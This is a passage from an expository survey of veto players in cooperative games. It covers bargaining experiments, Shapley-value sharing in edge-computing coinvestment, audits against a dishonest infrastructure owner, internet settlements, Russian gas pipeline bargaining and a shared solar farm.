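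The survey adds that members without a veto accepted smaller shares when delay cost more, and calls this consistent with the theory. This is true for committees in which nobody has a veto, where the smallest acceptable share falls from 32% to 17%. But the theory predicts that members who face a veto player will accept less when delay costs less, because waiting only makes their position worse. Their behaviour suggests that people hold out when delay costs little, even if they have little to gain.

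Communication can also help or hurt the stronger player, depending on whether the weaker players use it to compete with each other or to band together. The survey describes experiments in which five-member committees could talk before a proposal. Under majority rule, members privately told the proposer how little they would accept, and the proposer's share rose. Under unanimity, where everyone has a veto, members talked openly about fairness and the shares became more equal.

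Nunnari tested his model with 96 students in San Diego, who divided 60 tokens, worth $2, in each round. After every round, a die roll decided whether the game would continue, with a probability of 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. The higher probability gave players more reason to care about future rounds.

The ratchet appeared, and it moved more slowly when games were likely to last longer. Once veto players had at least two-thirds of the tokens, they still had at least that share in about 98% of the following rounds in the longer games and 97% in the shorter ones. Veto players also gave their partners more in the longer games, as the model predicts.

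The model wrongly predicts that a division giving all three players a good share will collapse at once. In the experiment, such divisions survived a typical round 80% of the time in the longer games and 55% in the shorter ones. The votes offer little evidence that fairness explains this. Players mostly voted for proposals that gave them more, and giving more to the third player never made a proposal more popular. Patient players may instead have kept these divisions because they saw that a member who helps the veto player today could be the next to lose out. The same reasoning sustains equal splits in the equilibria where they last.

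*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) points to another explanation. In this experiment on legislative bargaining in general, proposals moved towards equal splits as the number of possible rounds increased. Given how the other players voted, more equal offers earned proposers more in the longer games. If the same holds for committees with a veto player, more rounds would help O much less than the theory predicts, because the theory assumes that A and B work out how much worse their prospects become with each round.

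### When others can do without the veto player

Drouvelis and colleagues also studied what happens when a veto player loses the veto. In their first committee, O has three votes, A and B have two each, and a proposal needs five. They then add a fourth member with one vote and keep the threshold at five, so A, B and the new member can pass a proposal without O.

| Expected points out of 120 | O | A, and B | New member |
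|---|---|---|---|
| Three members, Shapley value | 80 | 20 | |
| Three members, bargaining model | 118 | 1 | |
| Four members, Shapley value | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Four members, bargaining model | 44.75 | 30.4 | 14.5 |

The two predictions are far apart while O has a veto and fairly close once O loses it. Under both, A and B gain from the newcomer, even though they share the money with one more person. Drouvelis and colleagues note that the large gain in the bargaining model was not certain to occur, since people often reject very small offers, and a veto player who could not get 118 points would have less to lose. They tested this and a third voting rule with 160 students in Nottingham, who each played ten games with changing partners. Average earnings moved in the direction the model predicts, and A and B earned more once O's consent was no longer essential.

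## An infrastructure provider that every coalition needs

Edge computing puts small computers close to their users, for example in mobile phone base stations or roadside units, so that data need not travel to a distant data centre. This shortens delays, which matters for services such as augmented reality, cloud gaming and driving assistance. The company that owns the sites, such as a network operator or a tower company, would have to install and maintain the computers. But users pay the firms that run the services, such as Netflix or a carmaker. The site owner has little reason to build if others collect the revenue, and the service firms cannot build on sites they do not own.

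The infrastructure provider could build alone and charge rent, but it would then carry the whole risk that demand falls short. Researchers at Télécom SudParis and their colleagues have studied another arrangement, in which the infrastructure provider and the service providers all pay for the computers and share the profits. The infrastructure provider has a veto in all their models, but its share of the gains varies because the models make different assumptions about how the service providers use the computers.

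### What each coalition is worth

*Coalitional Game-Theoretical Approach to Coinvestment with Application to Edge Computing* (Patanè, Kiedanski and colleagues, 2022) sets out the basic model. The players are one infrastructure provider, O, and any number of service providers. A coalition that includes O buys computing capacity at a price d per unit, installs it at O's sites and assigns each service provider a fixed part of it for several years.

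More capacity makes a service better, so its users pay more, but each extra unit brings in less than the one before. Let Rᵢ be the most that provider i's users would pay over the whole period if capacity were unlimited. It depends on how many requests they send and how much each request is worth when a nearby computer handles it. With capacity hᵢ, the provider earns

Rᵢ(1 − e^(−ξhᵢ)),

where ξ determines how quickly revenue levels off. Each coalition chooses the capacities that maximise its profit, so a coalition S that includes O has the value

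v(S) = max Σ [Rᵢ(1 − e^(−ξhᵢ)) − d·hᵢ],

where the sum runs over the service providers in S. A coalition without O has nowhere to install computers and makes 0, so O is a veto player.

One provider's capacity does not affect the price or revenue of any other, so the coalition can choose each capacity separately. It adds capacity for provider i until the revenue from one more unit equals its price, which happens at hᵢ = (1/ξ) ln(ξRᵢ/d). If ξRᵢ is less than d, the coalition buys nothing for i. Provider i therefore adds a fixed amount cᵢ to any coalition that includes O, regardless of the other members. The value of O together with a set of service providers is the sum of their cᵢ.

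The game is convex because no player's contribution shrinks as the coalition grows. A service provider adds 0 to a coalition without O and cᵢ to one with O, and O adds more when more service providers are already there. The Shapley value is therefore in the core.

### Half for the owner

If the players join in random order, service provider i comes after O half of the time and adds cᵢ. Otherwise it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is cᵢ/2. O gets the other half of each contribution, which gives it half of the total. This game is the additive case with any number of firms, and the nucleolus gives the same division.

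Suppose A's users would pay up to $160,000 and B's up to $40,000, and d/ξ is $10,000. The best capacities then give these results, in thousands of dollars:

| | O | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from users | 0 | 150.0 | 30.0 | 180.0 |
| Cost of capacity | 0 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 41.6 |
| Contribution cᵢ | | 122.3 | 16.1 | 138.4 |
| Shapley value | 69.2 | 61.1 | 8.1 | 138.4 |

A has four times B's demand but only twice its capacity, because returns diminish. Patanè and colleagues find a similar effect when they simulate two providers with this ratio of demand. In another simulation, they make each request to the smaller provider more valuable, as it might be for augmented reality, and each request to the larger one less valuable. Capacity then shifts to the smaller provider, which in the extreme case gets all of it despite having only a fifth of the requests. O's share remains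 half throughout.

O may also want capacity for its own services. Patanè and colleagues suggest adding a fictitious service provider to represent those services. O then gets half of that provider's contribution as owner and half as provider, so it keeps everything its own services add and takes half of what the others add.

### From profits to upfront payments

The players must pay for the computers before the revenue arrives. If player i pays pᵢ and later receives rᵢ, its profit is xᵢ = rᵢ − pᵢ. The payments must add up to the cost of the capacity, and the receipts must add up to the total revenue.

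These conditions leave a choice open, because a player can get the same profit by paying more now and receiving more later. Three ways to pay for the computers in the example all give O, A and B the profits in the table above:

| Upfront payment, thousands of dollars | O | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service providers keep what their own users pay | −69.2 | 88.9 | 21.9 |
| The three players share the revenue equally | −9.2 | −1.1 | 51.9 |
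| Everyone pays in proportion to their profit | 20.8 | 18.4 | 2.4 |

A negative number means the player receives money at the start. In the last row, O pays half of the cost and later receives half of the revenue, and every player earns the same return on its payment.

In the simulation by Patanè and colleagues, only the smaller service provider pays, while O and the larger provider receive money upfront. They attribute this to the importance of those two players to the coalition, but importance determines profits, and payments also depend on how the players share later revenue. If a provider keeps what its own users pay, its upfront payment is half the sum of its revenue and its capacity cost, which is always positive. The larger provider can therefore receive money upfront only if the players pool the revenue. The smaller one must then finance the whole project and rely on the others to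 pay it back. In the second row of the table, B pays $51,900 for a profit of $8,100, although its own users bring in only $30,000.

### Does the half come from a second veto?

Patanè and colleagues also explain the equal split intuitively. If one treats the service providers as a single player, they write, "it is actually a veto player as well", because nobody earns revenue without them. Two veto players should then get half each. They take the idea from *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization*, a 2014 preprint by Béal, Rémila and Solal that uses veto players to find a new set of conditions that only the Shapley value satisfies. In a unanimity game, the Shapley value gives every veto player an equal share.

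A coalition needs only some of the service providers, however, so none of them has a veto. The same is true in the substitutes case, where O gets 2/3.

More generally, suppose O makes m with one firm and 1 with both, where 0 < m ≤ 1. Whatever m is, a coalition makes something exactly when it includes O and at least one firm. O adds 0 when it arrives first, m when it arrives second and 1 when it arrives third, so its Shapley value is (1 + m)/3.

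| What O and one firm make, m | O's Shapley value |
|---|---|
| 1 (substitutes) | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (contributions add up) | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |

O's share is one half only when m is 1/2, which is the case where the service providers' contributions add up. The intuition of treating the service providers as one player gives the right number in this case because merging them changes nothing. It gives the wrong number when they are substitutes, because a merger would raise their joint payoff from 1/3 to 1/2.

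The argument about unanimity games works when applied to each provider separately. Each contribution cᵢ requires only O and provider i, so the two split it equally. The proof by Patanè and colleagues does not require a second veto player either, since it relies on O's marginal contribution being the sum of the contributions of the providers already in the coalition.

### Sharing the same capacity through the day

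The contributions add up in this model because each service provider has its own capacity all day. In practice, a computer that serves one firm's customers in the evening could serve another's during office hours. In *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025), the coalition reallocates its capacity every hour. In one example, a provider with mostly residential users gets more capacity in the evening, and one with business users gets more in the afternoon.

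This makes the service providers complements. Suppose A has customers only by day and B only at night. One unit of capacity costs 4 and lets each provider earn 6.

| | Separate capacity | Shared capacity |
|---|---|---|
| O with A, or O with B | 2 | 2 |
| O, A and B | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley value of O | 2 | 3⅓ |
| Nucleolus payoff of O | 2 | 2⅔ |

With shared capacity, one unit serves both providers, so they earn 12 and pay 4. O's share under the Shapley value falls from 50% to 42%, but its payoff rises because the total is larger. Service providers that share capacity can never make less together than separately, since they could always buy separate capacity. O's Shapley value is therefore at most half of the total. Fixed costs, such as the price of sending a technician, have the same effect because the providers can share them too.

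O's payoff also depends on the sharing rule. Sakr and colleagues use the nucleolus because it lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty. In this example, the nucleolus splits the total value equally among the three players, so O gets only a third.

### Uncertain revenues

The coalition has to choose its capacity before it knows how popular the services will be. Sakr and colleagues base their costs on cloud providers' prices, assuming $10.94 to install one virtual processor core and 2.25 cents an hour to maintain it. Over five years, maintenance comes to about $986 per core. The players pay for all of it at the start, so installing too much capacity is expensive.

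In this model, the coalition chooses the capacity and the hourly schedule that maximise its expected profit. The game with expected values always has a nonempty core, because O can receive the entire expected profit. It is harder to determine whether the grand coalition would still be stable once the players know the actual revenues.

Sakr and colleagues start from the robust core, which Doan and Nguyen defined in *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions* (2014), a study of sellers who must order stock before they know demand. Each player's percentage of the total is fixed in advance, as yᵢ, and the percentages must satisfy

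v(N) × Σ yᵢ ≥ v(S)

in every possible outcome and for every coalition S, where the sum runs over the members of S. *Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (2020) uses the same name for a related idea, the payoffs that lie in the core of every possible game when the value of the grand coalition is known.

When there is a veto player and the grand coalition makes a profit in every outcome, the robust core is non-empty exactly when no smaller coalition would have made more than the grand coalition in any outcome. Each player makes 0 alone, so no percentage can be negative and no group can get more than 100%. No percentages are therefore stable if a smaller coalition would have made more in some outcome. If this never happens, giving O 100% is stable, because every coalition that makes a profit includes O. The robust core can be empty if B's users turn out to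 pay less than B's capacity costs, because O and A would then have made more without B.

Few investments are safe in every conceivable outcome, so Sakr and colleagues look for the probability of stability instead. They calculate an amount of money δ such that the grand coalition is stable if every service provider's revenue stays within δ of its expected value. They then calculate a lower bound on the probability that a provider stays within this limit, and multiply these bounds together, assuming that the providers' revenues are independent. If a provider's revenues in different hours are independent and bounded, its lower bound is

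1 − 2 exp(−2δ²/Σ rₜ²),

where rₜ is the gap between its highest and lowest possible revenue in hour t. If they are not, the bound is 1 minus the variance of the provider's total revenue divided by δ².

They simulate three medium-sized service providers, one large one and one small one. Without the small provider, the bound is 1 even if demand in any hour can be anywhere between zero and twice what the players expected. With all five, the bound falls to 0 when demand can differ from expectations by 25%.

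The small provider has this effect because δ can be at most half of what the grand coalition loses if the smallest provider leaves. Adding a small provider therefore lowers the limit for everyone. At 25% uncertainty, the probability bound is 1 for the small provider, between 0.20 and 0.31 for the medium ones and 0 for the large one. The largest provider is bound to score worst because the calculation compares every provider's revenue swings with the same amount of money, but Sakr and colleagues conclude that it is hesitant and averse to risk. A lower bound of 0 also does not show that the coalition is unstable. In the same setting, even with the highest uncertainty, all six players made a profit in each of 100 simulated runs, because good and bad hours largely cancel out over the 43,800 hours in five years.

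### The chance of making a profit

Demand for a new service may also stay above or below the forecast for months, and good and bad hours then cancel out much less. The bound on stability becomes too low to be useful in that case, so Sakr and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of a profit:

1 / (1 + Var(U)/(E[U] − cost)²),

where U is the total revenue. If the expected profit is twice the standard deviation of revenue, the bound is 80%. If the two are equal, it is 50%.

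The test has one infrastructure provider, two service providers and demand that drifts over time. In the table, uncertainty is the weight of the random part of demand, from 0 to 1. The next three columns give the share of 100 simulated runs in which each service provider avoided a loss, and in which all three players did so at once. The last column gives the lower bound.

| Uncertainty | First service provider | Second service provider | All three players | Lower bound |
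|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 87% | 80% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| 1 | 79% | 69% | 54% | 50% |

The infrastructure provider, O, never made a loss, which Sakr and colleagues attribute to its veto. The service providers carry the risk, and at the highest uncertainty all three players avoid a loss in only about half of the runs. A ten-year investment is profitable more often than a five-year one, because the players have longer to recover the initial cost and demand keeps growing.

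The proof of the bound has a gap. It shows how likely the total profit is to be positive, which makes it possible for every player to profit, but the nucleolus can still give a player a loss. Suppose that in hindsight O and A would have made 10 without B, but B's capacity costs 4 more than its users pay, so the three together make 6. As Sakr and colleagues define it, the nucleolus gives O 3, A 5 and B −2. Percentages fixed in advance would avoid such a loss, but a player who expects to lose may be easier to satisfy with a share that depends on results.

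### Joining and leaving

In *Co-Investment in Mobile Edge Computing with Infrastructure Update and Dynamic Participation*, Sakr, Araldo and colleagues (2025) let the coalition change its capacity and members once a year. Newcomers pay an entry fee, and members who leave pay a penalty. This money compensates remaining members who would otherwise lose from the change. A trusted third party handles the payments and, among the memberships for which the payments balance, picks the one with the highest total profit.

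The penalty for leaving must be at least as large as the payoff the member would have received by staying. A service provider that would have earned 8 therefore pays at least 8 to leave. This rule makes leaving unattractive to anyone who still profits from the coalition.

In simulations over five years, O earns most when both capacity and membership can change, and least when neither can. Flexible capacity alone helps O more than flexible membership alone. The coalition can always admit a service provider and give it no capacity, so an extra member never lowers the total in any one year. Flexible membership therefore helps by letting providers join, and removing one helps only if the coalition has to reserve capacity for it.

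### Competing for a fixed capacity

*Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (Patanè, 2026) studies a coalition that has already bought its computers and cannot add more. A contract guarantees each active service provider a minimum capacity. Every day, the coalition gives the remaining capacity to the services that earn the most from it. The daily value counts only what the services earn, because the players have already paid for the computers.

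The service providers now compete for capacity, so each adds less when others are present. Patanè proves that this holds for any coalition that includes O, whether or not capacity is scarce. The providers are therefore substitutes, so O's Shapley value is at least half of the total, by the rule for a veto player who makes nothing alone.

Suppose the computers have 10 units of capacity and A earns 10 from each unit. B's earnings and guaranteed minimum vary:

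| | Without B | B earns 9 a unit, no minimum | B earns 9 a unit, minimum 4 units | B earns 5 a unit, minimum 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O with B only | | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| All active players | 100 | 100 | 96 | 70 |
| Shapley value of O | 50 | 65 | 63⅔ | 48⅓ |
| Shapley value of A | 50 | 20 | 18⅔ | 23⅓ |
| Shapley value of B | 0 | 15 | 13⅔ | −1⅔ |

In the last column, B takes 6 units that A could have used better, so admitting B lowers the total from 100 to 70. B adds 50 if it arrives right after O, but loses 30 if O and A are both already there. Its average contribution is negative, so B would have to pay to take part. The core is also empty in the last two columns despite O's veto, because O and A can make 100 without B, more than all three make together.

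Half of the daily value is more than half of the profit, because the daily value leaves out the cost of the computers. In the earlier two-provider example, half of the revenue would be $90,000 and half of the profit would be $69,200. Patanè therefore proposes a contract that sets aside part of the daily value for those who paid for the computers, in proportion to their payments, and divides the rest by the Shapley value. An investor that is inactive on a given day still gets its part as a co-owner. The simulations do not test whether this contract would persuade the players to invest.

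### A daily rule for membership

Patanè simulates five services: video, augmented reality, autonomous driving, connected sensors and cloud gaming. Their guaranteed minimums take up 63% of the capacity, and autonomous driving alone has 48%. Demand for each service follows a random walk.

Service providers join and leave the coalition by a rule modelled on value investing, in which an investor buys a share only if it seems worth much more than its price. Each day, O announces the coalition's value and each service provider's marginal contribution. A member leaves if its contribution is well below the average value per active service provider. An outsider joins if it would add a large enough fraction of the coalition's current value. The required margins are wider when demand is more volatile and when more time remains.

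In the main three-year run, the rule earned 12.4% more than fixed membership, which kept all five services active throughout. It earned 94.6% of what a planner with full information could have earned by choosing the best membership each day. The rule trailed fixed membership until day 473. Over 30 runs with different random demand, the median gain was 13.3%, and the rule earned more than fixed membership in 28.

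Autonomous driving was active on 20% of days, compared with 74% for both gaming and augmented reality. If it had been active every day, its Shapley payoffs over the three years would have totaled about −45,800 units of value. Under the rule, they totaled about +16,400. A simpler rule, which admitted any service that looked profitable by itself, kept all five active and gained nothing because it did not account for how much the other services could have earned with the same capacity.

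The gain depends on scarcity:

| Capacity | Median result compared with fixed membership |
|---|---|
| 80% of the main case | +35.3% |
| Main case | +13.3% |
| Twice the main case | −3.7% |

When capacity is plentiful, nearly all services add value, and the coalition should keep those that do. The rule still removes services that add less than average, so the coalition loses value. An alternative is to remove only services that reduce the coalition's value.

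The order in which services decide matters even more. The rule handles departures before arrivals and always takes the services in the same order. Reversing the order turned the median gain of 13.3% into a loss of about 31%. On 998 of the 1,095 days in the main run, at least one service would have joined or left under the rule whatever the membership, so the result on most days depends on where the process stops.

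### Why the owner needs auditing

A service provider cannot work out its own marginal contribution, because that contribution depends on the other services' traffic and earnings. Only O has this information, and O also has an interest in who joins.

Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that, under the Shapley value, any two players gain equally from each other's presence. B gets nothing without O, so O's gain from B's presence equals B's Shapley value. O therefore wants to admit any service provider with a positive Shapley value, even one that lowers the total.

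In the example where B earns 9 a unit and has a minimum of 4 units, admitting B reduces the total by 4. A's payoff falls from 50 to 18⅔, but O's rises from 50 to 63⅔. If B decides whether to join based on its contribution to the total, it should stay out, but O can gain 13⅔ by falsely announcing that B's contribution is positive.

Patanè proposes random audits. If an audit finds a false announcement, O loses the extra payoff and pays a penalty. Let G be what O gains from a false announcement that nobody detects, and α the daily probability of an audit. Lying brings O an expected (1 − α)G and costs it α times the penalty, so honesty is at least as good if the penalty is at least

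G(1 − α)/α.

With an audit on one day in four, the penalty for the false announcement about B must be at least 3 × 13⅔ = 41.

In the main simulation, the most O could gain from any change of membership averaged 114 units a day, about 7% of the average daily value. With audits on 15% of days, the average penalty would have to be about 647 units. Patanè also weighs the cost of audits against the size of the penalties to choose an audit frequency, which results in audits on 91% of days and an average penalty of about 11 units. Small penalties are enough when audits are frequent, but frequent audits leave O little freedom to run the system unsupervised.

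The result assumes that an audit always detects a false announcement, never accuses an honest owner and leads to immediate repayment. It also covers only one day's payoff at a time. Service providers further discount O's announcements until it has passed enough audits, so mistaken audits can keep useful services out. When Patanè made audits wrongly fail an honest owner 10% of the time and delayed the results by 30 days, the median gain over fixed membership fell from 13.3% to 11.9%.

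The audits check O's announcements, but service providers may also have reasons to mislead. In the 2022 model, a provider that hides a dollar of revenue loses 50 cents of its Shapley value and keeps the dollar. Patanè and colleagues assumed truthful reports in that model and left enforcement to later work.

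## When the infrastructure can be bypassed

In the edge-computing models, the infrastructure provider has a veto because services can run only at its sites. In practice, a service provider may have an alternative, such as a second mobile operator with poorer coverage. Suppose a service provider, A, can earn 1 with O's network, or a fraction k of that with Q's rival network. A needs only one network, so all three together still earn 1.

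O adds 1 if only A is ahead of it in the queue, which happens in one of the six orders, and 1 − k if both A and Q are ahead, which happens in two. O's Shapley value is therefore 1/6 + (1 − k)/3, or 1/2 − k/3. In the core, O gets at most 1 − k, because A and Q can make k without it.

| | k = 0 | k = 1/2 | k = 3/4 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of O | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 7/12 | 5/8 | 2/3 |
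| Shapley value of Q | 0 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/6 |
| Most that O can get in the core | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Nucleolus payoff of O | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |

O loses its veto as soon as k is above 0, which leaves A as the only veto player, because neither network earns anything without a service to run. O's payoff falls gradually as k rises. At k = 1 the game is the substitutes case with the roles reversed, and A gets everything in the core.

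A gains half of what O loses, and Q gets the other half. If A owns the rival network, A can make k alone, and O's Shapley value falls further, to (1 − k)/2. A gains k/2 from owning a network that it never uses, so it may be willing to build one just to get better terms from O. The network does not raise the total, so the cost of building it is wasted.

### Paying a provider that adds nothing

Q gets k/6 under the Shapley value although A never uses Q's network. A and O would do better without Q, so the division is not in the core for any k above 0. Cho and Yi (2011), in *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted Services with Multiple Content Providers*, find the same problem in online film and television services whose users, called peers, store content on their own disks and pass it on to others. This lowers the provider's costs, and a coalition's value is the cost it saves.

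A single content provider has a veto, because peers save nothing without content to distribute. If the provider's costs are decreasing and concave, each extra peer saves more than the one before. Vishal Misra and colleagues, whose work Cho and Yi build on, proved that the Shapley value is then in the core.

With two or more providers, the value of a coalition is the most it can save by dividing its peers among its providers. If all the cost functions are concave, the best plan is to send every peer to the same provider, and the other providers add nothing to the full group. They still receive a share of the savings under the Shapley value, because they would save something in a smaller group without the best provider, so the rest of the group would gain by expelling them.

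In one of Cho and Yi's examples, the first provider saves x^(3/2) per user when a fraction x of all peers helps it, and the second saves 2x/3. With every peer, the first saves 1 and the second 2/3, so k is 2/3. Their formulas give these payoffs:

| Shapley value | First provider and the peers | Both providers and the peers |
|---|---|---|
| First provider | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Second provider | | 0.11 |
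| All peers together | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The first provider and the peers could make 1 by themselves, but they get only 0.89 when the second provider joins.

Cho and Yi also prove that, with the same peers, a provider always earns more and each peer earns less when no other provider is in the coalition. If all the peers already work with the first provider, it has no reason to let the second one in. The peers cannot gain by bypassing the first provider either, since the second would pay each of them 1/3 instead of 3/5. Cho and Yi therefore propose a different rule that lets providers compete for peers by offering them a bonus out of their own share.

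The proof of instability requires a provider that contributes nothing. When costs are not concave, several providers may each be useful, and Cho and Yi leave open whether the Shapley value can then be stable.

### Settling accounts between internet networks

The internet consists of thousands of networks owned by separate internet service providers, which mostly settle payments in pairs. Ma, Chiu and colleagues (2010), in *Internet Economics*, argue that these agreements encourage selfish routing and discriminatory connections, which reduce total profits. They propose dividing the profits of all the networks by the Shapley value and enforcing this division globally. Each provider would then serve its own interest by choosing the routes and connections that are best for the whole internet.

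A new link between two networks raises only the values of coalitions that contain both of them, so under the Shapley value neither can lose from it and both gain equally, as A and Q each gain k/6 above. A third network can still lose, as O does. The settlement would therefore have to cover the cost of building links too, or A and Q might pay for a link that adds nothing to the total.

The settlement favours networks that alone reach the end users. In related work, Ma and colleagues call these "eyeball" providers and distinguish them from the providers that serve websites and those that carry traffic in between. If a household has only one broadband line, its eyeball provider has a veto over all the revenue that the household brings in. The standard calculation gives the following shares of that revenue:

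| Networks that can serve the household | Eyeball provider's share |
|---|---|
| One eyeball provider, one content network | 1/2 |
| One eyeball provider, two interchangeable content networks | 2/3 |
| One eyeball provider, nine interchangeable content networks | 9/10 |
| One eyeball provider, one content network, one transit network that both need | 1/3 |
| Two interchangeable eyeball providers, one content network | 1/6 each |

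Competition among content networks thus benefits the eyeball provider unless the household can also switch lines. The proposal depends on enforcement, because an eyeball provider with several content networks to choose from could otherwise sign with only one and ask for more.

### Pipelines around Ukraine

Russia's gas exports to Europe are the best-documented case of a bypass. In the early 2000s most of the gas crossed Ukraine and some crossed Belarus. Hubert and Ikonnikova (2009), in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power the Eurasian Supply Chain for Natural Gas*, modelled Russia and the countries its pipelines crossed or might cross. A coalition's value is the most profit it can make using the pipelines on its members' territory, given estimates of demand, production costs and transport costs. Russia has a veto because it is the only country in the model with gas to sell.

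With the existing pipelines, Russia and Ukraine could make 92% of the full profit, Russia and Belarus 51%, and all three 100%. Ukraine's Shapley value is therefore 92/6 + (100 − 51)/3, or about 32%. If Russia can also build Nord Stream, a pipeline under the Baltic Sea to Germany, it could make 57% alone and 72% with Belarus. This cuts Ukraine's share to (92 − 57)/6 + (100 − 72)/3, or about 15%.

| Shapley value, % of the profit | Russia | Ukraine | Belarus |
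|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pipelines only | 57.1 | 31.8 | 11.1 |
| Nord Stream also possible | 79.7 | 15.1 | 5.2 |
| All pipeline options possible at once | 82.4 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| All options, but new pipelines take time | 74.5 | 16.8 | 6.5 |

The full group would never build Nord Stream, because the existing pipelines are cheaper and large enough, but the option to build it still changes the shares. Other routes matter much less. A pipeline through Belarus, Poland and Slovakia to avoid Ukraine would lower Ukraine's share from 31.8% to 23.5% if it were the only option, but it has almost no effect once the others are available. Any coalition that could build it could also build a second pipeline along the existing route through Belarus and Poland, for nearly the same profit.

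The last row assumes a new pipeline takes four years to become available and the countries discount future profits by 10% a year. The options then count for about two-thirds of the result and the existing network for the rest. Hubert and Ikonnikova compared this row with what the transit countries received under agreements from 2001 and 2002, counting transit fees and discounts on their own gas imports. They estimated Ukraine's actual share at 17.0% to 22.4% and Belarus's at 5.7% to 6.5%. The nucleolus predicts only 10% and 2.5%. The Shapley value fits better, but the comparison depends on guesses about what the two countries would have paid for gas if they had not been on the route. With other plausible prices and costs, Ukraine's estimated share ranges from 13.6% to 26.9%.

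Hubert and Cobanli (2012), in *Pipeline Power*, widened the model to include other gas producers and the European regions that buy the gas. Russia has no veto in this model, because Europe can also buy from Norway, the Netherlands and others. They estimated how the Nord Stream, South Stream and Nabucco pipelines would each change every player's Shapley value, in billions of euros a year. South Stream would have carried Russian gas under the Black Sea, and Nabucco would have brought gas from the Middle East and the Caspian region through Turkey, bypassing Russia. The last two columns assume that Nord Stream already exists.

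| Change in Shapley value, €bn a year | Nord Stream | South Stream | Nabucco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +1.5 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Ukraine | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Belarus | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Norway | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Germany and neighbours | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Turkey | 0 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Annual cost of the pipeline | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Russia and Germany together gain €2.2 billion a year from Nord Stream, more than it costs, although Europe did not need the capacity. South Stream would do nearly the same job, so it would add little once Nord Stream existed, and its backers would gain only €1.0 billion a year. Nabucco would weaken Russia, but Turkey would get most of the benefit because the gas would have to cross its territory. Nord Stream opened in 2011, and the backers of the other two projects later cancelled them.

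In *The impact of Nord Stream 2 on the European gas market*, Sziklai, Kóczy and Csercsik (2020) studied a second pair of Baltic pipelines. In their model, a coalition's value is what it saves by using gas instead of a more expensive energy source.

| Change in Shapley value | Nord Stream 2 opens | Ukraine's route closes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | −30.3% | −71.8% | −69.9% |
| Russia and the countries grouped with it | +7.5% | −12.1% | +0.8% |
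| Germany and Switzerland | +13.8% | 0.0% | +23.8% |

Closing the Ukrainian route reduces the payoff of Russia's group by 12.1% without Nord Stream 2, but by only about 6.7 points with it. Russia's group would therefore lose less by carrying out a threat to cut Ukraine out if it had the new pipeline. *Nord Stream 2* (Kóczy, Csercsik and Sziklai, 2022), by the same researchers, assumes that opening the pipeline would lead to the closure of the Ukrainian route, and concludes that this would harm the security of Eastern Europe's gas supply.

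Nord Stream 2 never opened. Germany suspended its certification in February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia stopped deliveries through the first Nord Stream that summer, and in September explosions ruptured both of its lines and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2. Gas continued to cross Ukraine until the transit contract expired and deliveries stopped on 1 January 2025. This left TurkStream, which runs under the Black Sea to Turkey, as the only pipeline route for Russian gas to the European Union. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to end those imports too, by late 2027.

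The models did not predict that the Ukrainian route would close. By the bypass formula, the loss of Nord Stream should have strengthened Ukraine's position as a transit country. The models include only the money from gas, but in 2025 Ukraine gave up transit fees rather than let Russia go on earning from the route. Hubert and Ikonnikova also leave European buyers out of the game, so no coalition in their model can fail because customers refuse to buy.

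### Sharing a solar farm without a veto player

A joint investment can also be stable when nobody is indispensable. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models operators that build shared infrastructure, such as three data-centre companies that invest in a solar farm. Each company could build its own farm, so none has a veto. The companies use power at different times, so sharing a farm lets one company use what another leaves over.

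In the earlier example of shared capacity, A earns 6 by day and B earns 6 by night from the same unit, which costs 4. If each can build a unit without O, each makes 2 alone and they make 8 together, so any division of the 8 that gives each of them at least 2 is in the core.

Yu and colleagues prove that their game always has a core and find one division in it directly. They calculate how much an extra unit of demand in each hour would add to the full group's profit, and pay each company that price for every unit of its demand in that hour. In the example, the day and night prices must add up to 8, because an extra unit of demand in both periods would earn 12 and require another unit of capacity at a cost of 4. A smaller group would face the same technology and costs if it left, so at the full group's prices it receives at least as much as it could make by itself.

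In the case study, the farm runs for 20 years and the government pays 4 cents for each kilowatt-hour the companies use themselves.

| | Three separate farms | One shared farm |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, no subsidy | 14,363 kW | 14,287 kW |
| Profit, no subsidy | $22.348m | $22.367m |
| Capacity, with subsidy | 17,645 kW | 18,481 kW |
| Profit, with subsidy | $30.102m | $30.113m |

With the subsidy, the companies get $10.954 million, $10.698 million and $8.461 million. The arrangement is stable, but sharing brings only about $11,000 in total over two decades, because the companies have similar demand patterns and get sun at the same times. Drawing up a contract could easily cost more than that. Yu and colleagues expect the gain would be larger if the companies' busy hours differed more.

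The gain from cooperation is small, but the companies' payoffs depend heavily on the assumption that each can build alone. If one owner held the only suitable land, every coalition would need that owner. The landowner's Shapley value would then be almost exactly half of the total, or about $15 million, because the companies' contributions are nearly additive.

### Entry costs and access rules

Whether a veto assumption is sound therefore depends on what it would cost to bypass the owner. Suppose a rival could build a network as good as O's at a cost of c. A and the rival could then make k = 1 − c without O. O's Shapley value is 1/6 + c/3, and in the core O can charge at most c, the cost of duplicating its network. O has a veto only if duplication costs at least as much as the service is worth. Once the rival has built its network, c is already spent, so k rises to 1 and O's Shapley value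 falls to 1/6.

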